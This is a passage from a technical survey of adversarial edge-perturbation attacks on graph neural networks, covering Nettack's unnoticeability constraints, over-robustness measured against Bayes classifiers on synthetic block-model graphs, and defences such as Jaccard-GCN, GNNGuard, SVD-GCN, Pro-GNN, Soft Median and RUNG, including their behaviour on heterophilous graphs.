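where S is the paper's set of words, E(i, j) is 1 if words i and j have occurred together, and d(j) is the number of words that j has occurred with. Nettack allows the addition if this probability exceeds half of its largest possible value.

Suppose a paper contains only "Bayesian", which has occurred with 4 other words, and "method", which has occurred with 100. The largest possible probability is ½(1/4 + 1/100) = 0.13, so the threshold is 0.065. A word previously seen only with "Bayesian" scores 0.125 and passes, while one seen only with "method" scores 0.005 and fails. Appearing alongside such a common word is weak evidence that a word belongs in the paper.

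### What the tests cost the attacker

Even with both tests in force, Nettack made the surrogate misclassify its targets, and Zügner and colleagues concluded that the constraints don't hinder the attack. The word test did make the changes look more plausible. Without it, Nettack added "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models, although neither word had occurred before in the class it was added to. With the test, the words it added most often to neural network papers included "probabilistic" and "Bayesian".

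A constraint that barely weakens an attack may also rule out few changes to the graph. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined Nettack's link-count test and three others, which compare link counts, the clustering of neighbours, or the similarity of neighbours' features. Using PGD on Cora, they generated four times as many candidate edges as the attack budget allowed, then chose the ones that disturbed a given test least. This lowered the scores on the four tests by 64% to 100% and reduced the attack's effect by at most two percentage points.

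Such an attacker could change 5% to 12% of the edges before the scores rose noticeably above zero, and more than 10% before any test reached significance. The second figure is slightly unfair as a criticism of Nettack, because Jo and colleagues used the conventional p-value of 0.05, which Zügner and colleagues had rejected.

The proposed replacement is a model trained on only the altered graph to tell genuine edges from false ones. When Metattack changed 10% of Cora's edges, the model scored 0.89 at ranking genuine edges above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier based on link counts scored 0.55. Even a perfect detector would not show whether the changes had altered the right answer.

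### Rewiring a graph without changing any link count

A link-count test can miss changes in how classes connect. Suppose an attacker replaces edges i–j and u–v with i–v and u–j. All four nodes keep the same number of links, so Λ is exactly zero. But if i and j belong to one class and u and v to another, the swap turns two same-class edges into two edges between classes. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that an attacker can repeat this until a homophilous graph becomes heterophilous, while Λ stays at zero.

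The test has nevertheless stayed in use. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) uses it to keep an attack on explanation software stealthy. *Blackknife* (2026), an attack on graphs with several types of link, adds a link of the same type for each one it deletes at the target, so the target's neighbours change but its link counts don't.

### A synthetic graph with known probabilities

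To find out when the right answer changes, Gosch and colleagues generated graphs from a known recipe, the contextual stochastic block model. It works as follows for each node:

1. Flip a fair coin to choose one of two classes.
2. Draw the node's features from a bell-shaped distribution centred on a point that depends on the class.
3. Link the node to each earlier node with probability p if they share a class and q if they don't.

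The graphs have 1,000 nodes with 21 features each. Two nodes are linked with probability p = 0.63% if they share a class and q = 0.15% if they don't. An average node therefore has about 3.2 links to its own class and 0.7 to the other, almost exactly as in Cora. The remaining setting, K, is the distance between the two class centres in standard deviations. At K = 0.1 the features are nearly useless, and at K = 5 they identify the class almost perfectly.

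Anyone who knows how the graph was generated can calculate which class is more likely for a node, given its features, its links and the labels of the other nodes. The best possible strategy, known as the Bayes classifier, is to choose that class, and Gosch and colleagues treat its choice as the right answer. They study a node that joins a fully labelled graph and an attacker who, after training, changes only that node's links.

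If the classes are equally large, the Bayes classifier's log-odds in favour of class A over class B are

ln [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ] + (k_A − k_B) · ln [ p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ]

where x is the node's features and k_A and k_B are its numbers of links to each class. With the values above, each link multiplies the odds by about 4.3. Adding a link to the other class therefore does exactly as much as deleting a link to the node's own class, and it makes no difference which node of the other class the attacker chooses.

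### A node with two neighbours

If a node in class A has two neighbours, both also in class A, the links alone favour A by 4.3², or about 18 to 1. An attacker with a budget of two edges can delete both links, add two links to class B, or replace one neighbour with a node from class B. All three options change the odds by the same amount.

| Changes | Links to A and B afterwards | Odds from the links |
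|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 0 | 18 to 1 for A |
| 1 | 1 and 0, or 2 and 1 | 4.3 to 1 for A |
| 2 | 0 and 0, 1 and 1, or 2 and 2 | even |
| 3 | 0 and 1, 1 and 2, or 2 and 3 | 4.3 to 1 for B |
| 4 | for example 0 and 2 | 18 to 1 for B |

After two changes, the links cancel out and only the features indicate the node's class. At K = 1, features alone point to the wrong class for about 31% of nodes, so the right answer changes for roughly that share of nodes like this one. Nettack's experiments allowed two more changes than the node has links, which is four here. Four changes are enough to replace both neighbours, which completely reverses the odds while leaving the node with two links. At K = 1, fewer than 1% of such nodes have features strong enough to outweigh this.

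### Adversarial and over-robust examples

Gosch and colleagues use the right answer to split altered graphs into two kinds. Let f be the model under test, g the reference classifier, G the clean graph and G̃ the altered one. All predictions are for the same node.

| | Adversarial example | Over-robust example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | f(G) = g(G) | f(G) = g(G) |
| Right answer after the change | g(G̃) = g(G) | g(G̃) ≠ g(G) |
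| Model's prediction after the change | f(G̃) ≠ g(G) | f(G̃) = g(G) |

Suppose the features in the example are neutral. If a model switches to B after one change, the changed graph is an adversarial example, because A is still the better answer. A model that still predicts A after four changes is over-robust, but conventional robustness tests count this as a success.

The extreme case is a model that predicts the same class for every node. No attack can change its output, so it has no adversarial examples, but it is over-robust wherever a change to the graph changes the right answer.

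### How often common budgets change the right answer

Gosch and colleagues linked each test node to nodes of the other class and counted how often the Bayes classifier's answer changed. The table gives the percentage of test nodes for which it changed. The first row gives the Bayes classifier's accuracy from features alone.

| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without links | 59.0 | 68.4 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 99.3 |
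| 1 added edge | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 added edges | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 added edges | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 added edges | 73.0 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| As many as the node's links | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| The node's links plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The number of changes needed to alter the right answer for a node grows in proportion to its number of links. For K up to 3, the average number needed rarely exceeds the number of links, so a node with one link can tolerate about one change and a node with ten links about ten. Most nodes in these graphs, as in Cora, have five links or fewer.

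Global budgets can be even looser for individual nodes. On Cora, a budget of 5% of the edges allows 263 changes, and the attacker may concentrate them on a few papers with few edges.

### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

These figures show only that many of the permitted changes alter the right answer. To see how models respond, Gosch and colleagues counted the changes each model withstood, up to the node's number of links, and divided the count by the number of links. They then calculated what share of this robustness came after the right answer had changed.

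The result depends heavily on the attack. The deliberately weak attack links the target to nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to the target's. GR-BCD is a greedy attack, related to PR-BCD, that uses the gradients of the model under attack. The table gives over-robustness as a percentage of measured robustness.

| Model | Weak attack, K = 0.5 | Nettack, K = 0.5 | GR-BCD, K = 0.5 | Weak attack, K = 1.5 | Nettack, K = 1.5 |
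|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores links | 35.6 | 26.4 | – | 25.5 | 25.0 |
| GCN | 30.3 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 19.8 | 2.4 |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 15.2 | 1.1 |
| Label propagation alone | 13.7 | 5.4 | – | 8.9 | 5.4 |

Against the weak attack, the GCN is nearly as over-robust as a network whose predictions don't depend on edges. Against Nettack at K = 1.5, it has very little over-robustness, because its predictions mostly change before the right answer does. Most of Nettack's successes on these graphs are therefore genuine adversarial examples, even though its usual budget is large enough to change the right answer.

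Correcting for changes in the right answer can also reverse a comparison between models, depending on the attack. When the attack adds random links to nodes of the other class, label propagation looks like the least robust method at every K. After Gosch and colleagues made the correction, it was the most robust for K up to 0.5. With strong attacks, the corrected and uncorrected rankings largely agreed.

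Gosch and colleagues ran Nettack with and without its link-count test on a second type of synthetic graph, whose link counts do follow a power law. They measured nearly the same over-robustness in both cases.

### Adding the known labels

The weak attack has this effect because a GCN classifies a node using its neighbours' features but not their labels. If a new neighbour belongs to class B but has features typical of class A, the link barely changes the GCN's blend of features. The Bayes classifier also uses the neighbour's label, so it treats the link as evidence for B. Part of what the study calls over-robustness therefore arises because the GCN lacks the neighbours' labels.

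Label propagation supplies that information. It starts with a table Y that has one row per node and one column per class, with a 1 for each known label. It then repeats

F ← α S F + (1 − α) Y

where S is the adjacency matrix scaled by link counts, F holds the current class scores, and α sets how much weight the neighbours get. On its own, the method ignores features. To combine it with a GCN, Gosch and colleagues fill the rows of unlabelled nodes in Y with the GCN's predicted probabilities.

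At K = 0.5, this remedy cut the GCN's over-robustness against the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9% and raised its accuracy from 71.5% to 86.1%. Gosch and colleagues report that the remedy doesn't reduce accuracy, which is true where links matter most, but in their own results the GCN loses about one point when K is 3 or higher. At those values, the features are so informative that label propagation alone is less accurate than the GCN.

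### Why robustness and accuracy need not conflict

Some researchers have argued that making a classifier more robust must make it less accurate. Gosch and colleagues prove that no such trade-off exists for classifying a newly added node, if robustness takes account of the right answer. They consider a model that minimises

standard error + λ (λ₁ · adversarial error + λ₂ · over-robust error)

where the last two terms are the probabilities that an attacker can find an adversarial or over-robust example, and the weights can't be negative. If the Bayes classifier is among the models available and also serves as the reference, every minimiser is a Bayes classifier, however large λ is.

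The Bayes classifier has the lowest possible standard error, and it has no adversarial or over-robust error because it always agrees with the reference. Any model that disagrees with it on more than a negligible set of graphs has a higher standard error, which the other two terms can't offset because they are never negative.

The theorem shows that the goals are compatible, but not that a GCN can reach them. It is an open question in the paper whether common graph neural networks can represent the Bayes classifier at all. Robustness is also not sufficient by itself. With two classes, a model that always gives the opposite of the Bayes answer has zero adversarial error and zero over-robust error, because both errors are counted only when the prediction on the clean graph is correct.

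### From synthetic graphs to real ones

The Bayes classifier isn't available for Cora because nobody knows how the data was generated. Gosch and colleagues instead counted how many links to a single wrong class they could add to a paper before a GCN changed its prediction, choosing new neighbours with similar features as in the weak attack. On Cora-ML, the median paper with one link kept its predicted topic through more than ten additions. When they trained with few labels, papers with one link withstood over 40 additions on average on each of four citation networks. That average uses the highest count across the wrong classes.

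Gosch and colleagues conjecture that much of this robustness is over-robustness, which would follow if the right answer on these graphs also changes after about as many edits as a node has links. Label propagation reduced the counts at nearly the same accuracy, as it did on synthetic graphs, but it would do that whether or not the extra robustness was unwarranted. Jo and colleagues point out that extending the method to real graphs isn't straightforward. Cora has seven topics instead of two, and its links aren't independent draws with two fixed probabilities.

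The term "right answer" is also problematic. The block model assigns each node's label first and generates the links from it, so tampering with the links never changes a node's actual class, only the class that the evidence favours if every link is genuine. Forging ten citations doesn't change what a paper is about, and a fraudster who befriends honest customers is still a fraudster. A fraud detector that disregards those friendships is working correctly, yet the definition could count it as over-robust. The definition fits better when new links reflect a real change. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over a genuine social media account and tries to stay undetected while misusing it.

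### More realistic limits on the attacker

One response is to design attacks that do not change the reference classifier's answer. In *AHSG*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) start from the GCN's internal representation of each node. They mix it with those of other nodes in the same class, choosing the mixture that most increases the model's error, and then use PGD to find edges that produce roughly the same representation. They tested the attack on the block model at K = 0.5. The table shows the GCN's accuracy and the percentage of nodes the Bayes classifier still classified correctly.

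| Attack | GCN | Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 92.4 |
| Metattack | 65.3 | 81.0 |
| PGD | 60.7 | 83.2 |
| GraD | 59.3 | 78.3 |
| AHSG | 58.6 | 90.3 |

Metattack and GraD harmed the Bayes classifier more than the GCN, so much of their effect here may have come from changing the right answer. The comparison puts Metattack at a disadvantage because the GCN wasn't retrained. Yuan and colleagues' own attack harmed the GCN slightly more than any other attack did, but lowered the Bayes figure by only two points. An attacker therefore doesn't need to change the right answer to fool a GCN, at least on this kind of graph.

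Other proposals restrict which changes are possible. Jin and colleagues describe ReWatt, which moves existing edges instead of adding or deleting them. This disturbs some measures of overall connectivity less, but the swaps described earlier show that it can still change the right answer. Limiting the changes to each node addresses the problem more directly. *EvA* (2025), an attack based on evolutionary search, adds such limits because a global budget can let a node's link count more than double. For injected nodes, the homophily penalty described earlier serves a similar purpose, but ordinary edge changes barely affect the measure it uses.

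Attackers may also have limited access to the graph. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* cautions that real attackers may not be free to change arbitrary edges. Jin and colleagues describe a setting in which the attacker can reach only some of the nodes and may alter only a few of those. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) combines several of these ideas by listing the "fragile" edges that an attacker could change and setting one budget for the whole graph and another for each node. In a payment network, for instance, the list might include transfers from accounts the attacker controls but exclude those between two banks.

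## Patterns in adversarial edges and the defences built on them

An operator rarely knows which edges an attacker could have changed, but if false edges share recognisable properties, software can remove edges that have them or give those edges less weight. Many early defences do this, and several rely on patterns that researchers first saw in Nettack's edges.

### What Nettack's edges have in common

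*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, the 2020 journal version of the Nettack paper, analysed these patterns. In its experiments, Nettack could change only the target's own links. The paper compared the nodes that Nettack connected to the target or disconnected from it with all the nodes in the graph. According to Günnemann's summary, the added neighbours tend to have few links and features unlike the target's. They also tend to be peripheral, with few nodes within two steps and long paths to the rest of the graph. The neighbours that Nettack disconnected tend to have many links.

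That last pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because random deletions would also produce part of the difference. An attacker can disconnect a node only from its existing neighbours, and well-connected nodes are neighbours of many others, so a typical neighbour has more links than a typical node.

The same study trained a model to estimate a change's effect from these properties alone, to find out how much of the harm they explain, and used it to attack new graphs. The attacks often worked but were weaker than Nettack. Günnemann warns that all these patterns come from Nettack, and that other attacks might produce quite different ones.

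### Removing links between papers with no words in common

The simplest defence uses the difference in features. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* measures how alike two papers are by their Jaccard similarity:

J(u, v) = (words in both papers) / (words in at least one of them)

If two papers have 20 words each and share four, their similarity is 4/36, or 0.11. In one attack on Cora-ML, Nettack targeted a paper with three links. It removed a link to a paper whose similarity to the target was 0.113 and added links to two papers that shared no words with the target.

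The idea for the defence came from an experiment with a single target node, a paper in a citation graph. After Nettack's changes, a GCN misclassified the node with a confidence of 0.998. When training could also adjust the weight of every edge in the attacked graph, the GCN classified the node correctly with a confidence of 0.912. Training had given low weights to most of the links between papers with little in common.

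Adjustable weights add many parameters, so the final defence, usually called Jaccard-GCN, instead checks each edge once before training and deletes those whose nodes have a similarity of zero. On 40 targets in Cora-ML, this raised accuracy after Nettack from 2.5% to 60%. Accuracy on the clean graph hardly changed, at 80.7% with the filter and 80.9% without it.

Jaccard-GCN only catches false neighbours that share no words with the target, so an attacker can get past the filter by choosing papers that share one. A stricter threshold would make this harder, but there is little room to raise it, since anything above 0.113 would delete the genuine link in the example. The filter also needs node features, so it can't protect a graph like PolBlogs, which has none.

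### GNNGuard: judging neighbours in every layer

Jaccard filtering makes one decision per edge, using the original words. *GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) instead compares nodes in every layer of the network, using the cosine similarity of the vectors that the layer receives. This similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

If node u has n neighbours with a nonzero similarity s, their weights are

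α(u, v) = s(u, v) / Σ s(u, k) × n/(n + 1)

where the sum covers all of u's neighbours k. The node itself gets 1/(n + 1). With three neighbours at similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights are 0.45, 0.225 and 0.075, plus 0.25 for the node itself. A plain average would give each of the four 0.25.

GNNGuard then prunes suspicious edges. Each edge has two weights, one from each end, and a small learned function turns them into a score. GNNGuard drops the edge if the score falls below a threshold. Finally, it mixes each layer's weights with those of the previous layer so that the graph doesn't change abruptly between layers. In tests on arXiv, removing the pruning step lowered a GCN's accuracy under attack from 42.5% to 35.0%, while removing the mixing lowered it only to 40.5%.

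Zhang and Zitnik illustrate GNNGuard with a paper on internet technology that had four citations. Nettack added four false links to papers on artificial intelligence, and a retrained model assigned the paper to that field. With GNNGuard, the model trained on the same altered graph classified the paper correctly, with a confidence of 0.489, down from 0.536 before the attack.

In Zhang and Zitnik's broader test on CiteSeer, their defence raised a GCN's accuracy on Nettack's targets from 17.5% to 72.0%. They describe this as comparable to performance without an attack, which was 72.1%. That comparison probably makes the defence look more effective than it is. The targets were nodes that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so its original accuracy on them should have been well above 72%.

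GNNGuard assumes that false neighbours look less like the target than genuine ones do. An attacker can therefore try to evade it by connecting the target to nodes of another class with similar features. The weights are also relative, so if all three neighbours in the example had a similarity of 0.1, each would still get the full 0.25, and only pruning could reduce their influence.

Attackers who inject nodes have even more freedom, because they choose the new nodes' features. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) describes an attack that keeps the distribution of similarity between nodes and their neighbours close to that of the clean graph. On one version of CiteSeer, the attack lowered the similarity of a small number of nodes from about 0.9 to about 0.7, which a similarity-based defence is unlikely to detect.

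### Edges that don't fit the main structure

Another pattern involves only the links. Any adjacency matrix can be written as a sum of simple layers:

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a graph's adjacency matrix as a sum of components, each with a singular value σ that measures its size. Components with large singular values describe broad structure, such as groups with many internal links, while those with small values describe local detail, sometimes called the high-frequency part. According to *DeepRobust* (2020), a software library of attacks and defences, Nettack mainly changes the small singular values. Entezari and colleagues used this observation in their 2020 defence, SVD-GCN, which keeps only the largest components and trains an ordinary GCN on the result.

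Suppose a graph has two groups of four nodes, and every node has a link to itself and to each member of its group. The graph's adjacency matrix has two singular values of 4, and the rest are zero. Adding one false edge between the groups changes the two 4s to 4.30 and 3.79 and creates two small singular values, 0.79 and 0.70. Rebuilding the matrix from only the two largest singular values and their vectors lowers the false edge's weight from 1 to 0.45.

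The approximation spreads the rest of the false edge's weight over new links, each with a weight of 0.18, from each end of the edge to the three other nodes in the opposite group. Each end therefore still gives that group a total weight of about 1. In this example, the defence replaces one neighbour with a blend of its group, which helps only if the attacker had picked an unusually harmful node.

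*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* explains that in real graphs, the leading singular vectors usually have large entries for only a few nodes. An edge between two other nodes almost vanishes from the low-rank approximation, whether it is false or genuine. This may be why *DefenseVGAE* (2020) found that SVD-GCN doesn't always perform well on clean data.

SVD-GCN assumes that false edges don't fit the graph's broad structure. An attacker who knows the defence can choose edges that fit it by connecting nodes with large entries in the leading singular vectors.

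### Pro-GNN: learning the graph and the model together

Pro-GNN looks for a cleaner graph while it trains the model. It replaces A with a matrix S of adjustable edge weights and, in simplified form, minimises

‖A − S‖² + a‖S‖₁ + b‖S‖\* + c Σ S(i, j) ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + L_train

where a, b and c set the importance of each term. The first term keeps S close to the given graph. The second adds up the edge weights, which favours a graph with few edges. The third adds up the singular values, which favours broad structure. The fourth penalises links between nodes with different features, and the last is the usual training error. Training alternates between updating the model with S fixed and updating S with the model fixed.

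In the graph with two groups, the false edge raises the sum of the singular values from 8 to 9.58, so deleting that edge lowers the third term. Deleting a link within a group of the clean graph would raise the sum from 8 to 9.12. The term therefore distinguishes the two kinds of edge in this example, but computing it makes training Pro-GNN very computationally intensive.

Pro-GNN combines the assumptions of Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN, so an attacker has to find edges that join similar nodes and also fit the graph's broad structure. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* points out that attackers can add a defence's extra terms to their objective and search for such edges directly.

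### Replacing the average

Another approach leaves the edges in place but limits the harm one neighbour can do. If five neighbours send the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 100, their mean is 20.8 and their median is 1. By changing the fifth value, an attacker can move the mean as far as they like without changing the median.

Features are lists of numbers, so the median has to be extended to lists. One option is the medoid, the list with the smallest total distance to all the others. In the example, each 1 has a total distance of 99 and the 100 has a total of 396, so the medoid is 1. Picking a single neighbour discards the other neighbours' features, and the choice can jump when the inputs change slightly, which makes training difficult. The Soft Medoid therefore takes a weighted average in which a neighbour's weight falls exponentially with its total distance.

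Computing distances between all pairs is slow for well-connected nodes. A node with 100 neighbours has 4,950 pairs. Geisler and colleagues avoid this in the Soft Median. It first takes the median of each feature separately and then measures how far each neighbour is from that central point. The weights are proportional to

exp(−distance / T)

where the temperature T controls how sharply the weight falls. (With many features, the method also divides the distance by the square root of their number.) In the example, T = 20 gives a result of 1.18 and T = 100 gives 9.4. A very high temperature gives the ordinary mean, and a very low one gives the median.

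The value 100 exaggerates the problem on citation networks, where each feature is 0 or 1. GCN also gives a link less weight when the nodes at its ends have more links. Suppose an attacker adds a fifth neighbour to a node with four. If the new neighbour has no other links, its weight is 0.29, so its words can add at most 0.29 to any entry in the target's blend. If it has 99 other links, the limit is 0.04.

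A false neighbour can still do serious damage because it can change many words at once, each in a direction that favours the wrong class. Each of its entries looks ordinary, but their combination is an outlier. A plain median of each feature would also discard useful information, since a word that two of five neighbours share has a mean of 0.4 but a median of 0. The Soft Median avoids this because it uses the medians only to set the weights. In deeper layers, or on graphs with continuous features, values like 100 become possible again.

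Both methods assume that most of a node's neighbours are genuine. A node with d links combines d + 1 values, including its own. The original Nettack experiments allowed d + 2 changes, which is always enough for false neighbours to outnumber genuine values. The Soft Median is often combined with graph diffusion, which links each node to others that short random walks from it frequently reach. This gives nodes with few links more values to combine, although an attacker's edges also affect where the walks go.

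### RUNG: ignoring distant neighbours

Even a median shifts a little with every outlier. The median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3. Adding one value of 100 moves it to 3.5, and adding a second moves it to 4. The shift grows as the attacker adds edges.

RUNG, whose name comes from "robust unbiased aggregation", aims to remove this bias. Suppose each neighbour pulls a node's value towards its own. In an average, the pull grows with the distance between the two values. In a median, it is the same at any distance, so every false neighbour adds to the shift. In RUNG, the pull weakens with distance and reaches zero at a cutoff γ. The weight of an edge between nodes at distance y is

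max(0, 1/(2y) − 1/(2γ))

With γ = 10, a neighbour at distance 99 gets zero weight, so adding any number of such neighbours does not change the result. RUNG repeats the calculation as the nodes' values change, so it can drop an edge at one step and use it again at a later one.

An attacker can respond by choosing neighbours just inside RUNG's cutoff, but each has less influence there, so the attacker needs more of them. RUNG also ignores genuine neighbours that happen to be very different, because it doesn't distinguish them from false ones.

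### Defences that don't try to identify false edges

Some defences try to make the model less sensitive to any change. RGCN represents each node as a distribution, with a mean and a variance for every feature. When it combines information from neighbouring nodes, it gives less weight to features with a high variance. If the weight is exp(−variance), for example, a feature with a variance of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.90, and one with a variance of 2 gets 0.14.

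RGCN relies on tampering showing up as high variance, so an attacker can evade it by choosing neighbours with low variance. In Zhang and Zitnik's tests on Cora, a GCN classified 25.0% of Nettack's targets correctly without a defence and 21.5% with RGCN. They suggest that RGCN's noisy layers can't absorb the effect when all the false edges are around one node.

During training, GRAND makes several copies of the graph's features and sets the features of randomly chosen nodes to zero in each copy. It then averages each copy over neighbourhoods of several sizes and passes the results through the same small network. Part of the training loss penalises different predictions for the same node, which teaches the model not to depend on any one neighbour. Several false neighbours whose features all suggest the same class can defeat this. If GRAND dropped each node's features half the time, five false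 neighbours would all be dropped in only one copy in 32 on average.

More recent designs also limit sensitivity. Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, presents GCORN, a GCN designed to resist feature attacks. Training keeps its weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stops small changes in the features from growing as they pass through the weights. The constraint doesn't change the blending step, so an attacker can still make many small changes that add up at one node.

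The same thesis describes RobustCRF, which corrects the predictions of a trained model without retraining it. It uses a conditional random field, a statistical model of outputs that depend on one another, to make predictions agree across graphs with similar structure. This assumes the model is right about most graphs close to the altered one. If the attacker's changes push the target far past the decision boundary, the model may give the similar graphs the same wrong prediction.

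### Why nodes with few links are easier targets

All these defences have less information to use when the target has few links. Suppose a model takes an unweighted average in which the target and its genuine neighbours each contribute a margin of 1 and each false neighbour contributes −3. A target with two genuine links has three genuine values, including its own, so the attacker needs two false neighbours to change its predicted class, while a target with 29 has 30 genuine values, so the attacker needs eleven.

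Nodes with few links are also more vulnerable to feature changes. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* notes that a node's other neighbours can mask a changed word if it has many of them. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because Gosch and colleagues found that the correct label also changes after fewer edits when a node has few links.

Nodes with few links are also the most useful ones to attach to a target, because the GCN's scaling gives them more influence, as *Structack* (2021) proves. A model that takes a plain average has no such scaling, so a neighbour's link count doesn't affect its weight in the first averaging step. The link count still affects the second step, because a neighbour with few links passes on mostly its own features, while a hub passes on mostly other nodes' features.

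### Attacks on heterophilous graphs

Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and Pro-GNN all treat a link between unlike nodes as suspicious. That makes little sense on a heterophilous graph, where most genuine links join nodes of different classes.

Zhang and Zitnik adapted GNNGuard to measure similarity by how often nodes occupy each of 73 positions in small subgraphs, the same positions that GOttack later used to choose new neighbours. They tested this on rings with house-shaped attachments, labelling each node by its position in the pattern. Under Nettack, the adapted defence raised a GCN's accuracy from 38.5% to 71.5%. However, the operator needs to know in advance which kind of similarity matters, and these graphs were designed so that position determines the label.

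In *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) worked out theoretically which changes are harmful. Their model averages features twice and has no ReLU. Each node's features are a noisy copy of its label, and every node has the same share h of neighbours in its own class. The attacker makes one change after training.

On a homophilous graph, they prove that a change harms the target only if it reduces homophily, by adding a link to another class or removing one to the target's own class. They also prove that changing the target's own links does more harm than changing links further away. A change can reduce homophily and still do little damage, which fits the weak results of DICE, an attack that makes only changes that reduce homophily.

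On a heterophilous graph, which changes are harmful depends on how many links the two nodes have. If either the target or the node at the other end has few links, the harmful changes are still those that reduce homophily. If both have many, adding a link within a class can be harmful. A well-connected node's aggregated features come mostly from its neighbours, and on such a graph most of those neighbours belong to other classes, so a new neighbour from the target's own class brings in the features of other classes.

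The theorem's condition for this reversal is hard to meet. Snap, a sample of a patent network, has five classes and a homophily of 0.134. If the target and its new neighbour have the same number of links, the formula requires each to have about 25, whereas the average node in Snap has about five.

Zhu and colleagues then let Nettack make one change to each target on five graphs and examined the 587 successful attacks. All but one added a link. The table shows how many of the changes increased heterophily, judged by the nodes' true classes and by the classes a GCN predicted on the clean graph.

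| Graph | Homophily | By true class | By predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.804 | 100% | 100% |
| PubMed | 0.802 | 100% | 100% |
| CiteSeer | 0.736 | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 | 0.531 | 50% | 100% |
| Snap | 0.134 | 65% | 100% |

FB100 is a Facebook network with two classes, so random links would also join nodes of different classes about half the time. On all five graphs, the attacks connect nodes that the model assigns to different classes. On citation networks, a GCN's predictions are accurate enough that this looks like a pattern in the true classes.

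### Keeping a node's own features separate

A structure attack can't change the target's own features, so Zhu and colleagues recommend processing those features separately from its neighbours' features. Several models for heterophilous graphs already did this. GraphSAGE, for example, concatenates a node's own vector with the average of its neighbours' vectors and learns how to use each part.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this helps in a simple case. They consider a layer that gives a fixed weight α to the node itself and shares 1 − α among its neighbours. If the graph is homophilous and α is larger than the node's share in a plain average, a harmful change affects this layer less than it affects the plain average. For a node with four neighbours, a plain average gives the node a weight of 1/5, and a new false neighbour gets 1/6. If α is 1/2, the false neighbour gets 1/10.

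They also tested the idea by using Nettack to poison each graph with as many changes as the target had links. The table gives the percentage of targets that each retrained model classified correctly. GAT is an undefended graph network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and GPR-GNN is another model that keeps a node's own features separate.

| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | FB100 | Snap |
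|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 13.9 | 8.9 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GNNGuard | 58.3 | 59.4 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| SVD-GCN | 53.3 | 28.9 | 41.7 | 25.0 |
| GPR-GNN | 21.7 | 24.4 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 36.7 | 31.7 | 33.9 | 16.7 |
| GraphSAGE with SVD | 71.7 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 26.7 |

GNNGuard works well on the citation networks but classifies almost no target correctly on FB100, where feature similarity is a poor indicator of which links are genuine. GraphSAGE does better there, and combining it with the low-rank approximation gives the best results in the table on all four graphs. On FB100, that combination scored 60.0% with and without the attack. The results on Snap are hard to interpret because no model reached much more than 30% even on the clean graph.

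The design alone isn't enough, because GPR-GNN has it and still fails on FB100. Part of GraphSAGE's advantage may also come from the test, since Nettack's changes were chosen using a surrogate that resembles a GCN and may transfer less well to a model that treats a node's own features differently. The design also depends on those features being reliable, so an attacker who can change them should target this part of the model.

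### A recent defence for both kinds of graph

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) base *GJDNet* on the observation that attacks tend to reverse a graph's usual pattern of connections. In their measurements, the min-max attack links dissimilar nodes on homophilous graphs and similar nodes on heterophilous ones.

This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that Nettack mostly linked nodes of different classes on Snap, a heterophilous graph. The two studies used different attacks, and Cui and colleagues compared features while Zhu and colleagues compared classes. Neither result supports the claim that attacks always reverse the existing pattern.

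The GJDNet defence turns each node's features into several shorter lists and compares neighbours separately in each. A false neighbour may stand out in one comparison and look normal in another, so GJDNet can ignore it in the first and keep the link in the second. It decides which neighbours to ignore by measuring whether a few extreme values skew the similarities, as 0.05 does among 0.7, 0.7, 0.65, 0.6 and 0.05. The filter detects unusually high values as well as unusually low ones, so it doesn't rely on similar neighbours being trustworthy.

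GJDNet also changes the final classification by giving each class a centre and a radius. It treats a node outside every class's sphere as ambiguous or possibly attacked, whereas an ordinary classifier assigns every node to a class, however unusual the node looks.

The filter depends on false neighbours being rare and having extreme similarities. An attacker could instead add several with moderate similarities, which would look less lopsided, or add false neighbours to a node that has few genuine ones for comparison.

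### Which patterns depend on the attack or the graph

The best-supported pattern is that harmful edges bring in evidence for another class. On a homophilous graph, this follows from how a GCN blends features, and both the theorem and the experiments support it. The pattern is much less useful for detecting an attack across a whole graph, because a small attack changes overall homophily only slightly. *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (2022) derives how far added edges between classes lower homophily. On Cora, adding 5% more edges, all between different classes, would lower it only from 0.81 to 0.77.

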